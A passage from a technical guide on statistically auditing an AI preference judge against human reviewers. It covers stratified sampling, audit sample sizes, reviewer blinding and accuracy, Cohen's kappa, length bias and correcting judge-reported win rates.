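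Stratifying by confidence ensures that reviewers audit some high-confidence pairs, and stratifying by length can expose a preference for padding. The company could split pairs with a large length difference by whether the judge chose the longer or the shorter response. If reviewers disagree with the judge on 30% of the first group and 15% of the second, the judge is probably overrating length. Sampling by recency is useful where the content keeps changing. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* describes a weekly sample of about 300 items, stratified by the judge's decision and weighted toward newer titles.

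### From strata to one figure

Let W_h be stratum h's share of all pairs, n_h the number of audits in it and a_h the agreement found there. The estimate of overall agreement is

a = Σ W_h a_h

and its variance is

Var(a) = Σ W_h² a_h(1 − a_h) / n_h

The standard error is the square root of the variance. The formula leaves out a correction for auditing a large part of a stratum, but the correction would make almost no difference here because the company audits at most 2% of any stratum.

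The weights matter most when the company oversamples part of its traffic. Suppose it audits 200 pairs from each of its three strata and finds the same agreement in each stratum as at launch: 160 matches in everyday chat, 152 in coding and 140 in health. The unweighted agreement is 452 out of 600, or 0.753, which is almost 3 points below the launch baseline of 0.782 only because the mix of the sample has changed.

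To correct this, the company gives each audited pair a weight of one divided by its selection probability.

| Stratum | Pairs | Audits | Weight of each audit | Matches | Estimated matches in all traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday chat | 70,000 | 200 | 350 | 160 | 56,000 |
| Coding | 20,000 | 200 | 100 | 152 | 15,200 |
| Health advice | 10,000 | 200 | 50 | 140 | 7,000 |
| All | 100,000 | 600 | | 452 | 78,200 |

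The total is again 0.782. The same weights apply to any other figure the company calculates from the whole sample, such as how often reviewers preferred the shorter response.

The shares W_h should come from the week's actual traffic. If health prompts double, as they did when the company signed up the clinics, the launch shares would give too little weight to health. A second figure calculated with the launch shares is still useful, because a fall that appears only with the current shares comes from the change in the mix of prompts.

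The estimate is unbiased even if the strata are inaccurate. If a classifier puts some coding prompts in the chat stratum, they still have a known chance of selection and the right weight. The mistake only makes the comparison between coding and chat less clear. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the weighted estimate is unbiased for any strata and any allocation, provided that every stratum gets at least one label. In practice each stratum needs at least two, because one label isn't enough to estimate the variation within it.

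### Dividing 600 audits

The simplest rule is *proportional allocation*, which makes each stratum's share of the audits equal to its share of the traffic. For the example company, this means 420 chat audits, 120 coding audits and 60 health audits.

*Neyman allocation*, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, minimizes the standard error of the overall figure for a given number of audits. It sends more audits to strata where the outcome is harder to predict:

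n_h ∝ W_h √(a_h(1 − a_h))

The square root is the standard deviation of a single audit. It peaks at 0.5 when agreement is 0.5, and falls to zero as agreement approaches 0 or 1. The launch figures give 0.400 for chat, 0.427 for coding and 0.458 for health. Multiplying these by the traffic shares and scaling to a total of 600 audits gives about 408 for chat, 125 for coding and 67 for health.

| Allocation | Chat / coding / health | Standard error, overall | Standard error, health | Chance of detecting a fall in health from 0.70 to 0.55 |
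|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 420 / 120 / 60 | 1.68 points | 5.9 points | 40% |
| Neyman | 408 / 125 / 67 | 1.68 points | 5.6 points | 43% |
| Extra health | 360 / 120 / 120 | 1.72 points | 4.2 points | 67% |
| Equal | 200 / 200 / 200 | 2.10 points | 3.2 points | 88% |

The last column compares one week's health audits with another's, using a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed.

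Neyman allocation reduces the variance by only 0.2% here, which is equivalent to about one extra audit a week. The gain is small because the three strata have similar standard deviations, as they will in any pipeline where agreement is between roughly 0.65 and 0.85 in every stratum.

Neyman allocation also optimizes only the estimate of overall agreement, which is not always what the company most needs to know. If agreement on health pairs falls from 0.70 to 0.55, reviewers will reject nearly half of the judge's health labels, but overall agreement will fall by only 1.5 points. With proportional allocation, a week-to-week comparison of overall agreement would detect that drop about 9% of the time.

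Equal allocation is far better at detecting the fall in health, but it makes the overall figure less precise. Its 600 audits estimate that figure only about as precisely as 386 proportionally allocated ones would. The compromise in the third row moves 60 audits from chat to health, which raises the overall standard error by only 0.04 points and cuts the standard error for health by almost a third. Most teams with a small, high-stakes stratum should probably do something similar.

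Stratifying by the judge's confidence can make Neyman allocation worthwhile. Suppose the judge is confident on half of the company's pairs, and agreement is 0.95 on that half and 0.614 on the other. Average agreement is still 0.782, but the standard deviations are now 0.22 and 0.49. Neyman allocation assigns 186 audits to the confident half and 414 to the rest, and the overall standard error falls to 1.44 points. A simple random sample would need about 820 audits to be as precise.

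Liu and colleagues found gains of this kind when they estimated the accuracy of language models on exam-style questions. They had a small model answer each question ten times, grouped the questions by how much its answers varied, and used that variation to decide how many questions to label in each group when testing a larger model. On one set of 3,000 questions, with budgets from 50 to 800 labels, proportional allocation reduced the mean squared error to 91.4% of that from simple random sampling. Their approximate Neyman allocation reduced it to 83.7%, close to the 82.8% possible with perfect knowledge of the standard deviations. Across four benchmarks, the method needed 15% to 28% fewer labels for the same precision.

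These questions had answer keys, and the researchers note that noisy labels on open-ended tasks could hide such gains. Human preferences are noisy, so a team auditing a preference judge will probably save less.

Allocating by confidence also means fewer audits of the confident pairs, where new errors are hardest to notice without an audit. If the judge starts making confident mistakes, the estimate stays unbiased, but its standard error will be larger than planned. The company should update its allocation using results from previous weeks, never from the week it is sampling.

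### How many audits a comparison needs

Suppose the company wants to compare agreement in two periods and detect a fall from p₁ to p₂. The approximate number of audits needed in each period is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5% for a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance (the test's *power*) of detecting a fall of that size. For a fall from 0.80 to 0.75, the brackets contain 0.16 + 0.1875 = 0.3475, the denominator is 0.0025, and n is about 1,090.

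| Fall in agreement | Audits needed in each period |
|---|---|
| 0.80 to 0.70 | 290 |
| 0.80 to 0.75 | 1,090 |
| 0.80 to 0.78 | 6,500 |
| 0.70 to 0.55 | 160 |
| 0.70 to 0.65 | 1,370 |

At 600 audits a week, detecting a 5-point fall takes almost two weeks of audits in each period, and detecting a 2-point fall takes almost eleven. Halving the size of the fall roughly quadruples the number of audits needed, so a team auditing at about this rate can't promise to detect small changes quickly.

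The table applies to a single stratum as well as to all traffic. The 160 health audits needed to detect a fall to 0.55 would take nearly three weeks to collect under proportional allocation and less than a week under equal allocation. Equal allocation makes the estimate of overall agreement less precise, so the company would need about 55% more audits than the table gives if it also wants to compare overall agreement.

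A large launch test reduces the number of audits needed later. If the baseline of 0.80 came from 5,000 random pairs, detecting a fall to 0.75 would take about 650 new audits instead of 1,090. This works only if the launch pairs came from ordinary traffic and the reviewers still apply the same standard.

These numbers are for one planned comparison. A company that makes the same comparison every week and acts on the first significant result will have more than a 5% chance of a false alarm.

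### Too many strata, and strata drawn afterwards

Stratifying by everything in the earlier table would leave too few audits in each stratum. Three tasks, five languages, two judge versions, three policy versions and three levels of confidence make 270 combinations, or about two audits for each. Some combinations would have no traffic in a given week, and others would get one audit or none, so the company could not calculate a proper standard error.

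Extra strata stop helping well before that. Liu and colleagues tried two, three, five and eight strata, and the average error relative to simple random sampling was 88.5%, 85.8%, 83.7% and 85.5%, respectively. Two strata left easy and hard questions mixed, and eight left too few labels in each stratum. Five strata gave the lowest error, but the difference between five and eight is small, and the best number will differ for other data.

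The company can study a feature without stratifying by it. It could use three task strata, perhaps splitting one of them by confidence, and record the language, the versions and the length difference for every audited pair. It can then calculate agreement for any group defined by these features, using the same weights. But it can't control how many audits a group receives unless it stratifies by that group, so it should reserve strata for groups that are both important and small.

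Redefining strata after seeing the results makes false alarms more likely. Suppose an analyst notices in a week's disagreements that the judge did badly on health questions about children that users sent at night. The analyst could have picked out many other groups, and with enough groups to choose from, some will look bad by chance. If the analyst checks 20 independent groups at the 5% level and nothing has changed in any of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Moving a group's boundary to include a few more disagreements raises that chance further.

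The analyst may still be right about the children's questions. The company can add them as a stratum from the following week and test the idea on pairs it draws after fixing the definition. The original audits keep the selection probabilities they had when the company drew them, even if the groups have since been renamed.

### Giving each pair its own probability

Instead of using strata, a team can train a model to predict how likely the judge and a reviewer are to agree on each pair, and then audit more often where the prediction is uncertain. The estimate uses the prediction for every pair and corrects it with the audited ones:

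a = (1/N) Σ [f_i + (y_i − f_i) s_i / π_i]

Here N is the number of pairs, f_i is the predicted chance of agreement on pair i, and y_i is 1 if the judge and reviewer agree and 0 if they don't; s_i is 1 if the team audits the pair and 0 otherwise, and π_i is the probability of auditing it. Pairs that nobody audits contribute only their predictions. On average, the corrections cancel out the errors in the predictions, so the estimate is unbiased even if the predictor is bad.

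But a bad predictor can make the estimate very imprecise. Suppose the model predicts with high confidence that the judge is right about a pair, and gives that pair a selection probability of 0.0001. If the pair is sampled and the reviewer disagrees with the judge, the correction counts 10,000 times. In a week of 100,000 pairs, that one audit lowers estimated agreement by 10 points.

A minimum rate prevents this. If each pair's probability is the average of a uniform 0.6% and the rate the model assigns, no pair's probability can be below 0.3%, and no single audit can move the estimate by more than about a third of a point. Strata need minimum rates for the same reason. Liu and colleagues added 0.75 to each stratum's estimated standard deviation, which is at most 0.5, so sampling rates could differ between strata by a factor of at most about 1.7. Versions of their method that weighted every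 question individually did no better than simple random sampling.

Sfyraki and Wang (2026), in *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, tested whether the uncertainty-based part of such a mixture helps. Earlier work by Tijana Zrnic and Emmanuel Candès had weighted the uncertainty-based and uniform rates equally. When Sfyraki and Wang reran that work's experiment on a post-election survey, the confidence intervals were slightly narrower with all the weight on the uniform rate. Results were similar on two other real datasets, of politeness ratings and wine reviews, and on one synthetic dataset.

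They also analysed rules that set the sampling rate from past data without looking at the current item. The best of these is the constant rate that the budget allows, which for the example company is 600 out of 100,000, or 0.6%. For rules that do look at the current item, the evidence is only experimental. Over 50 trials on each dataset, a rule that quickly settled at the constant rate gave intervals about as narrow as those from the uncertainty-based rule.

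Both rules beat a baseline that the paper calls "uniform sampling", probably because of better predictions rather than the choice of uncertain items. Both methods retrained their predictors as labels came in, while the baseline never updated its predictor, and a nearly constant rate did as well as the uncertainty-based one.

None of the datasets was an audit of an AI judge, and a judge with very informative confidence scores might give a different result. Still, a team with limited time has little reason to build a separate uncertainty model for sampling. Sampling from a few confidence strata should capture most of any gain, and the team can explain the method to whoever checks the audit.

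### Searching for weak groups

Random sampling is a slow way to find small groups of errors. If the judge fails on one pair in a thousand, auditing 600 random pairs has only about a 45% chance of finding a failure. Adaptive methods search more efficiently by using each human label to choose the next pair to review, but their results are suited to different questions than those of an audit.

Adaptive selection can be used to repair labels. *AURA* (Zhang, Hung and colleagues, 2026) starts with a small set of human-checked pairs and trains a model to estimate, for every other pair, whether the judge's choice matches the human one. The method sends uncertain pairs to people, updates its estimates and reverses the labels it predicts are wrong. On 2,949 pairs of answers to coding questions, a GPT-5.4 judge matched human preferences 63.92% of the time. Correction using about 101 human labels raised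 agreement to 67.20%. Four standard methods, each given 590 human labels, made the judge's labels worse.

Most of AURA's gain came from spreading the information in the human labels to similar pairs. With a Gemini 2.5 Flash judge, the full method improved accuracy by 3.33 points when it selected which pairs to review and by 2.80 points when it chose them at random. Without the step that trains the model's representation of the pairs, random selection did better, gaining 2.59 points against 1.17. Even for repairing labels, then, targeted review has only a small advantage, which in this test depended on that training step. Targeted review also overrepresents uncertain cases, so the judge's agreement with humans on the selected pairs can't be taken as its agreement on all traffic.

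A second use is to show that a system does poorly on some group of cases. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, test the claim that a system meets a minimum standard in every group that makes up at least a given share of the cases (5% in their experiments). The auditor can choose the next case by any rule that uses only past results, and can stop at any time, without raising the stated false-alarm rate.

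The test works like a series of bets. The auditor starts with a stake of 1 and, before each label, picks a group that might be below the standard. Suppose the standard is 0.83 agreement and the auditor bets that the group's true agreement is 0.73. A disagreement multiplies the stake by 0.27/0.17, or about 1.59, and an agreement multiplies it by 0.73/0.83, or about 0.88. If every group meets the standard, the stake is not expected to grow and has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. If the auditor keeps betting on a group whose true agreement is 0.58, the stake should reach 20 after roughly 25 labels.

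In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues applied this to a language-model system that extracts facts about patients' social circumstances, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. The system's output matched human annotations in 88% of 2,268 comparisons, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across the 28 categories. The adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the categories with low agreement without being given the categories, working from a numerical representation of each query's text. In the paper's simulations, an auditor that was given the location of the fault needed only 15 to 25 labels.

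Searching for difficult cases is faster, but the researchers point out that the resulting labels can't be used to estimate average agreement, or even agreement within a particular group. In the clinical-notes example, a sample concentrated on the weak categories would make a system with 88% agreement look much worse. It is also hard to interpret an audit that finds no fault. In the simulations, weaker search strategies often passed systems that had a fault because they hadn't searched where the fault was.

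The example company could spend 50 extra labels a month on such a search, and it should keep them out of its weighted estimate. If the search shows that the judge does badly on, say, questions about children's doses, the company knows that a problem exists but not how common or severe it is. To measure that, it can make those questions a stratum in the next random draw. About 160 random audits would estimate the judge's agreement on them with a standard error of less than 4 percentage points.

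## Collecting human labels and measuring agreement

After the example company draws its 600 pairs, human reviewers label them. The audit treats their labels as the reference, so anything that biases reviewers towards the judge's verdicts or makes them less careful will change the measured agreement, even if the judge hasn't changed.

### What the reviewer sees

A reviewer of the ibuprofen pair should see the prompt, the two responses and the written guidelines. The labelling tool should hide the judge's choice, confidence and rationale. It should also hide the pair's stratum, because a reviewer who knows that the judge was unsure may go looking for a mistake. The tool should randomize the order of the responses separately for each reviewer, so that any tendency to favour the response read first doesn't consistently help one side. Always showing the judge's winner first would also reveal the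 judge's choice.

The best evidence for hiding the judge's choice comes from an experiment in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), which recruited 410 crowdworkers for a labelling task with no single right answer. In the main part, five people read each of 200 excerpts from New York community conversations about COVID-19 and marked which of 20 themes it contained. Some worked unaided, while others saw GPT-4's suggested themes as text, as text with a note that an AI had written it, or already highlighted on the form.

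The majority's labels overlapped with GPT-4's by 40% among unaided workers and by 81% to 87% among those shown suggestions, whether or not the tool disclosed that the suggestions came from an AI. GPT-4's average F1 score, which combines the share of its labels that were right with the share of the right labels it found, was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones, even though GPT-4's own labels were the same in both comparisons.

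The suggestions did not save time either. Unaided workers took 54 seconds per excerpt and assisted ones took 66 to 79, although the assisted workers also had to rate the suggestions. Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge*, a Google guide for software teams, recommends having an AI write the first labels and experts correct them, because it says checking is faster than judging from scratch. This is bad advice for an audit, which is meant to find out what people would choose without the judge.

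Experts choosing between two responses may be harder to sway than the crowdworkers in Schroeder and colleagues' study, who were given a deliberately ambiguous task. But even a modest influence would distort measured agreement. Suppose reviewers who can see the judge's choice accept it on 30% of pairs and judge the rest as they otherwise would. True agreement of 0.782 would then be measured as 0.847, and a fall of 5 points would be measured as 3.5, making the decline harder to detect.

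### Ties and pairs that reviewers cannot judge

Besides choosing one of the two responses, reviewers should be able to answer "tie" when neither is better and "cannot tell" when they don't know enough to choose, perhaps because the prompt lacks context or the question needs a pharmacist. The company should send "cannot tell" pairs to someone better qualified and record them as missing if nobody can decide.

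Ties need a scoring rule because the judge usually has to pick a winner. Suppose reviewers call 60 of the 600 pairs ties, and the judge matches them on 422 of the other 540. Leaving out the ties gives an agreement of 0.781, counting each tie as half a match gives 0.753, and counting ties as errors gives 0.703. Any of these rules can work, but if a company changes its rule after launch, measured agreement will change even if the judge and the data have not.

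If the company leaves out ties, it should report how many there were. A new policy that writes two nearly identical responses to many prompts will produce more ties. Excluding them removes difficult pairs from the calculation and may raise agreement. Forcing reviewers to choose doesn't avoid the problem, because they will guess on ties and match the judge about half the time. On average, this has the same effect as counting each tie as half an agreement, but it adds noise.

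### How reviewer errors enter the figure

Let j be the probability that the judge chooses the truly better response, and h the probability that a reviewer does. A pair has only two responses, so the judge and the reviewer agree when both are right and also when both are wrong. If their errors are independent,

observed agreement = jh + (1 − j)(1 − h)

For a judge that is right 85% of the time and reviewers who are right 80% of the time, the four possible outcomes are:

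| | Reviewer right | Reviewer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge right** | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| **Judge wrong** | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Observed agreement is 0.68 + 0.03 = 0.71, well below the judge's true accuracy. More than half of the disagreements are the reviewer's mistake.

If the reviewers get worse and are right only 75% of the time, agreement falls to 67.5%, although the judge has not changed. If the reviewers had stayed the same, that fall would have meant that the judge's accuracy had dropped from 85% to about 79%. The company cannot tell from agreement alone whether the judge or the reviewers got worse, so it also has to measure the reviewers' accuracy.

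### Measuring the reviewers

The simplest check is to have two people label the same pairs without seeing each other's answers. If each is right with probability h and their errors are independent, they will agree with probability

c = h² + (1 − h)²

which the company can solve for h:

h = ½ (1 + √(2c − 1))

By this formula, the 73% to 77% agreement between annotators in the *RLAIF vs. RLHF* summarization data means each annotator was right about 84% to 87% of the time. The judge's 78% agreement with people would then mean it was right about 88% to 91% of the time.

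The company can also show a reviewer the same pair twice. Chrome for Developers suggests that a team with only one expert have that person relabel a random 10% of the items a week later, without seeing the first answers. For the example company, that would be 60 pairs a week, mixed in with new ones and shown with the responses in the opposite order. A reviewer who often picks the other response the second time is either guessing or unsure of the guidelines.

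Consistency on repeated pairs overstates a reviewer's reliability, because the reviewer may remember the first answer or make the same mistake twice. A reviewer who always prefers the friendlier response will be perfectly consistent. Repeated pairs can therefore be used to detect carelessness and vague guidelines, but detecting a steady bias requires comparing the reviewer's labels with those of other reviewers or an expert.

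Independence is also a doubtful assumption. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) compared people's answers to 68 survey questions with the same people's later answers and with a language model's predictions. On average, people repeated their answers 82% of the time. The questions people answered less consistently also tended to be harder for the model, with a rank correlation of 0.64. The same is probably true of preference pairs, since a pair of almost equally good responses is hard for both people and AI judges.

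This shared difficulty raises agreement. Suppose the judge and the reviewers are both right on 95% of the easy half of the pairs, while on the hard half the judge is right 75% of the time and the reviewers 65%. Their overall accuracies are still 85% and 80%, but they now agree on 74% of pairs instead of 71%. A team that assumed independence would calculate the judge's accuracy as 90%. So these formulas are better for showing how far reviewer error could move the agreement figure than for estimating the judge's true accuracy.

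Reviewers who use AI tools are harder to detect because they may pass all of these checks. Someone who pastes every pair into a chatbot will be fairly consistent and will agree with colleagues who do the same. When Schroeder and colleagues highlighted GPT-4's suggestions on the form, the share of cases in which all five workers agreed rose from 8% to 38%, so a manager who judged quality by agreement would have preferred the labels made with the suggestions.

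If 20% of the company's human labels actually come from a chatbot that matches the judge 90% of the time, observed agreement rises from 0.71 to about 0.75. If more reviewers start using chatbots each month, the rise in agreement could hide the judge getting worse. The guidelines should therefore allow reviewers to look up facts, such as a drug interaction, but forbid them to ask an AI which response is better. The company can also plant pairs on which its experts clearly preferred one response and the common AI models chose the other. A reviewer who misses most of these but does well on other pairs may be relying on AI.

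### How many people should label each pair

Having three people label every pair makes each reference label more reliable, but for the same money the company can audit only a third as many pairs. Pandita, Korn and colleagues at Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology studied this trade-off in *Forest vs Tree* (2025). They built a simulator from five sets of human labels on subjective questions, such as whether a comment was toxic or a chatbot conversation was safe. The simulator generated answers for two models, one that answered as people did and one whose answers contained added noise. They then varied the total number of human labels from 100 to 50,000 and the number per item from 1 to 500, to see when a statistical test could reliably show that the first model was better.

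The best number of labels per item depended on the measure. For scoring models by how often they matched the majority vote, one or two labels per item worked best on four of the five datasets. The fifth had 12 possible answers, while the others had two to five. In one simulation with 2,500 labels, the better model scored higher 86% of the time with one label on each of 2,500 items, but only 65% of the time with ten labels on each of 250. Measuring how well a model matched the full spread of opinion required 40 to 240 labels per item.

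Korn and Welty (2026), two of the researchers, say in their summary, *Building better AI benchmarks*, that teams that want to capture the range of opinion often need more than ten raters per item for reliable results. For matching a majority vote, they too recommend more items. An audit that counts matches on two-way choices is closer to the majority-vote case.

Other evidence is mixed. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating n documents once gave more stable rankings of systems than rating n/2 documents twice. But a later paper from the Google and Rochester group, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026), resampled real labels instead of simulating them from a fitted model. One label per item was still best for majority-vote accuracy on the toxicity data, but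 40 and 100 labels per item were best on two other datasets. None of these studies tested audits of a preference judge.

The formula for observed agreement gives a more direct answer for the example company. Suppose the judge is right 85% of the time and each reviewer is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. A majority of three reviewers is right 89.6% of the time.

| 600 labels spent as | Observed agreement | Effect of a 5-point fall in the judge's accuracy | Standard error |
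|---|---|---|---|
| One label on each of 600 pairs | 0.710 | 3.0 points | 1.9 points |
| Three labels on each of 200 pairs | 0.777 | 4.0 points | 2.9 points |

Using three reviewers per item makes the measured fall in agreement larger, but it increases the standard error by a greater proportion. As a result, 600 labels in groups of three detect a change in the judge only about as well as 414 single labels. The company also can't switch methods between audits, because the table shows that going from one reviewer to a majority of three would raise agreement by almost 7 points with the same judge.

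A sensible plan is to collect one label on each of the 600 pairs and two more on a random 60 of them. At the $0.67 per comparison estimated in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, the extra 120 labels would cost about $80 a week. The company uses the first label on every pair to calculate agreement with the judge, and the extra labels to estimate how often reviewers agree with one another. After a month it has 240 pairs with three labels, enough to estimate reviewer agreement with a standard error of about 3 percentage points. Health pairs may justify three reviewers every time, because a mistaken reference label could hide a dangerous answer, as long as the company applies the same rule every week.

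The number of reviewers also matters. If four people label 150 pairs each, one person's dislike of emoji can affect a quarter of the audit. In the 2026 paper, Pandita and colleagues accounted for the same people rating whole batches of comments. On the toxicity data, this raised the number of labels needed to compare two models on accuracy from 500 to 2,500. Formulas that treat every label as independent, like those used for the table, will therefore understate the uncertainty if only a few people do the labelling. The company should assign pairs to reviewers at random and store an anonymous reviewer identifier with each label, so it can check whether the result depends on one person.

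### Settling disagreements between reviewers

Before labelling begins, the company should write down how it will resolve disagreements between reviewers. Three reviewers can vote, and two can pass the pair to a senior expert. If reviewers settle disagreements by discussion, they should submit their own labels first, and the company should keep those labels. Researchers often don't report how they resolved disagreements. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) examined 284 computational linguistics papers in which people had evaluated long AI-written texts. According to a Hindustan Times article on the review by the engineer Spurthi Tallam, more than half of the papers did not report how well reviewers agreed, and less than a third explained how they had resolved disagreements.

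Tallam gives the example of a chatbot that correctly explains who qualifies for a government scheme but leaves out the application deadline. One reviewer passes the answer because the rules are accurate, while another fails it because the citizen would miss out. A vote would settle the label but not the underlying problem, which is that the guidelines don't specify whether omissions count. Correcting the label is enough if a reviewer has only overlooked the deadline, but if the guidelines are at fault, the company has to revise them and recheck earlier batches.

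Some disagreements can't be fixed this way. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites researchers who argue that variation among human labels isn't always noise to remove. If 60% of people prefer the friendlier of two accurate answers, a judge that always picks the majority's choice will agree with a randomly chosen reviewer only 60% of the time on that pair. If the company keeps the individual labels, it can tell such pairs apart from those where nearly every reviewer disagrees with the judge.

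Sending a pair to a second expert only when the judge and the first reviewer disagree saves money but overstates the judge's accuracy. In the earlier table, the judge was right and the reviewer wrong on 17% of pairs. An expert who is always right would overturn the reviewer's labels on those pairs, raising measured agreement from 71% to 88%, but the judge's true accuracy is 85%. The other 3% are pairs on which the judge and reviewer made the same mistake, so the expert never sees them. To correct for this, the company should also send the expert a random sample of the pairs on which the judge and reviewer agreed, and weight the results accordingly.

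### Agreement beyond chance

Two people who flip coins will agree on half of all pairs. *Cohen's kappa* measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

κ = (A − E) / (1 − E)

Here A is the observed agreement, and E is the agreement two labellers would reach if each assigned labels at random but kept their overall share of each label. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

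Kappa is most useful when one label is much more common than the other. In an example from Chrome for Developers, 90% of the test items should pass, so a judge that passes everything is right 90% of the time. The agreement expected by chance is also 90%, so the judge's kappa is 0. When Mei and colleagues coded papers, their coders matched the lead researchers on 81% of yes-or-no questions and 69% of multiple-choice questions, but the kappas were almost identical, at 0.51 and 0.52. This is because coders are less likely to match by chance when there are more options.

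For preference pairs shown in random order, kappa adds almost no information beyond raw agreement. Each labeller picks the first response about half the time, so E is 0.5 and κ = 2A − 1. Agreement of 0.782 therefore gives a kappa of 0.56. But if the company records each choice as "new policy" or "old policy" instead of first or second, kappa also depends on how often each policy wins. Suppose the judge picks the response people prefer 80% of the time, whichever policy wrote it. If the new policy's win rate among people rises from 50% to 90%, agreement stays at 0.80 but kappa falls from 0.60 to 0.35. A team that tracked kappa would think the judge had got worse, when only the policy had improved.

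Fixed thresholds for kappa also need care. Chrome for Developers advises teams to revise their guidelines until experts reach a kappa of at least 0.61 with one another. If their labels were balanced, the *RLAIF vs. RLHF* annotators had a kappa of about 0.46 to 0.54, which is below that threshold. Clearer guidelines might have raised it, but people also have different tastes in summaries. Guidelines strict enough to remove that disagreement could produce labels that no longer represent what people prefer.

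### Errors by direction and by order

Overall agreement doesn't show whether the judge's errors favour one kind of response. The company can check by splitting its audits according to which response the reviewers preferred. Suppose a simple random sample of 600 pairs gives these results:

| Reviewers preferred | Pairs | Judge agreed | Judge disagreed | Judge's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The longer response | 330 | 300 | 30 | 9% |
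| The shorter response | 270 | 169 | 101 | 37% |
| All | 600 | 469 | 131 | 22% |

Agreement is 0.782, the same as at launch, but the judge picks the longer response far too often. A judge that was wrong on 22% of pairs in each row would have the same overall agreement. The company could also split the pairs by friendliness, formatting, language, or which policy wrote the response. As with strata, it should choose the main splits in advance.

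The errors in the table can also be grouped by the judge's choice. The judge picked the longer response 401 times and was wrong 101 times, or 25%. It picked the shorter one 199 times and was wrong 30 times, or 15%. These rates describe the labels that go into training, whereas the error rates in the table describe the judge's behaviour on each kind of pair. The rates by choice will change if people start to prefer longer responses more often, even if the judge's error rate on each kind of pair stays the same.

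*Order consistency* is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same response after the two swap places. It needs no human labels, so the company can measure it on far more than 600 pairs. When the judge's choice changes with the order, exactly one of the two orders gives the label people would choose, so a pipeline that runs each pair once, in random order, will get half of these labels right. With order consistency of 85% and overall agreement of 0.782, the judge must match people on about 83% of the pairs where its choice is stable.

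A pipeline that averages both orders, as *RLAIF vs. RLHF* did, should measure consistency before averaging. A sudden drop in consistency is an easily obtained sign that the judge or its input has changed, though high consistency doesn't prove that the judge is accurate.

### Correcting a win rate that the judge reports

Teams also use a judge to choose between policies by counting how often it prefers the new policy's response. An imperfect judge usually gets this *win rate* wrong. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) corrects the win rate with a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening tests.

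Let θ be the true win rate, meaning the share of pairs on which people prefer the new policy. The judge's *sensitivity*, q₁, is the probability that it picks the new policy when people do. Its *specificity*, q₀, is the probability that it picks the old policy when people do. The judge reports a win for the new policy in two situations, when it correctly recognises one and when it misses a win for the old policy, so the win rate it reports will be

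p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

If the judge's reported win rate is 0.60 and both rates are 0.80, the corrected win rate is 0.40 / 0.60 = 0.667. The judge's errors pulled the reported rate towards one half. The formula requires q₀ + q₁ to be greater than 1, because a judge that does no better than guessing provides no information about the true win rate.

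The two rates come from pairs that people have also labelled, so they are uncertain as well. For a very large number of judge labels, the approximate variance of the corrected figure is

[(1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

where m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of human-labelled pairs won by the old and the new policy. With 600 random audits in the example, about 200 and 400, the standard error is 2.7 points. Simply taking the win rate from the 600 human labels would give a standard error of 1.9 points. The correction removes the bias, but a judge of this quality contributes too little to beat the human labels used to correct it.

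Lee, Zeng and colleagues worked out when the corrected judge does better. If the two rates are equal and the true win rate is one half, both rates must exceed about 0.854. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two anonymous models. None was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, even GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. On Chatbot Arena, the correction still reduced the average bias for all six models tested when GPT-4.1-mini was the judge and 10% of the votes were used to estimate its error rates. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

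Another method is to average the human label minus the judge's label over the audited pairs and add the result to the judge's reported rate. In the example, this has a standard error of 1.8 points, slightly lower than with the human labels alone. It works well when the audits come from the same traffic as the win rate, but it can fail with old audits. Suppose the company measured the judge when the two policies were evenly matched. The judge's errors in the two directions cancelled, so the average difference was zero. When the new policy's true win rate rises to 0.667, the judge reports 0.60 and this method leaves it unchanged. Rogan and Gladen's formula still gives 0.667, because it requires only that the judge's two rates stay the same.

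Judge drift breaks that condition. If both rates have fallen to 0.75, a reported win rate of 0.60 implies a true rate of 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70, but a company still using the launch rates will calculate 0.667. The mistake can also look like a change in the policy. If the true win rate stays at 0.667 while the judge gets worse, the reported rate falls to 0.583 and the old correction gives 0.639. The company would conclude that its new policy had lost almost 3 points.

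The rates can change even if the judge stays the same. Lee, Zeng and colleagues warn that response length, style and the type of prompt may affect a judge differently in different datasets, and suggest estimating separate rates for groups such as short and long responses. In a preference pipeline, training changes these features. Their method also assumes the human labels are correct, so careless reviewers will make the judge's rates look too low and the correction too large. The company should estimate the rates again from fresh audits whenever the judge, the policy or the reviewers change. Even up-to-date rates correct only the total, and can't be used to fix individual training pairs because they don't identify which labels are wrong.

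## Deciding when a fall in agreement is an alarm

Agreement measured on a few hundred pairs goes up and down by chance. If the judge agreed with reviewers on 80% of everyday chat pairs at launch and on 77% of this week's 420 chat audits, the judge may have got worse, or the sample may contain more hard pairs than usual. Before seeing the results, the company needs to write down a rule for telling these apart.

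### The tolerated loss
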